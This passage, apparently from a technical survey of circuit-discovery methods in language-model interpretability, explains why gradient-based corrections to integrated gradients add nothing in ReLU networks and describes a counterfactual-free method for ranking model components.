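These gains depend on smooth activation functions, which many current language models have. In a ReLU network, H is zero wherever it exists, so the correction adds nothing. For example, if a neuron y has output min(y, 1), resetting y from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. But the gradient and second derivative at y = 2 are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Dividing the path into parts helps because the method then samples gradients at several points, but in a ReLU network this is just IG with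 left endpoints. Zhang and Wang leave the effect of the ReLUs in sparse autoencoders to future work.

All of these refinements still depend on the counterfactual prompt, which acts as the baseline. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite evidence that different counterfactuals for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. Their method scores components without a counterfactual. It collects weight gradients over many paraphrases of a prompt, extracts the directions that the gradients share, and ranks each component by its part in those directions. The scores do not divide a change in output among components, so completeness does not apply. On twelve tasks with GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its IG variants. To evaluate the rankings, they still replace the activations of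 top-ranked components with counterfactual ones and measure how quickly the model's behaviour changes.
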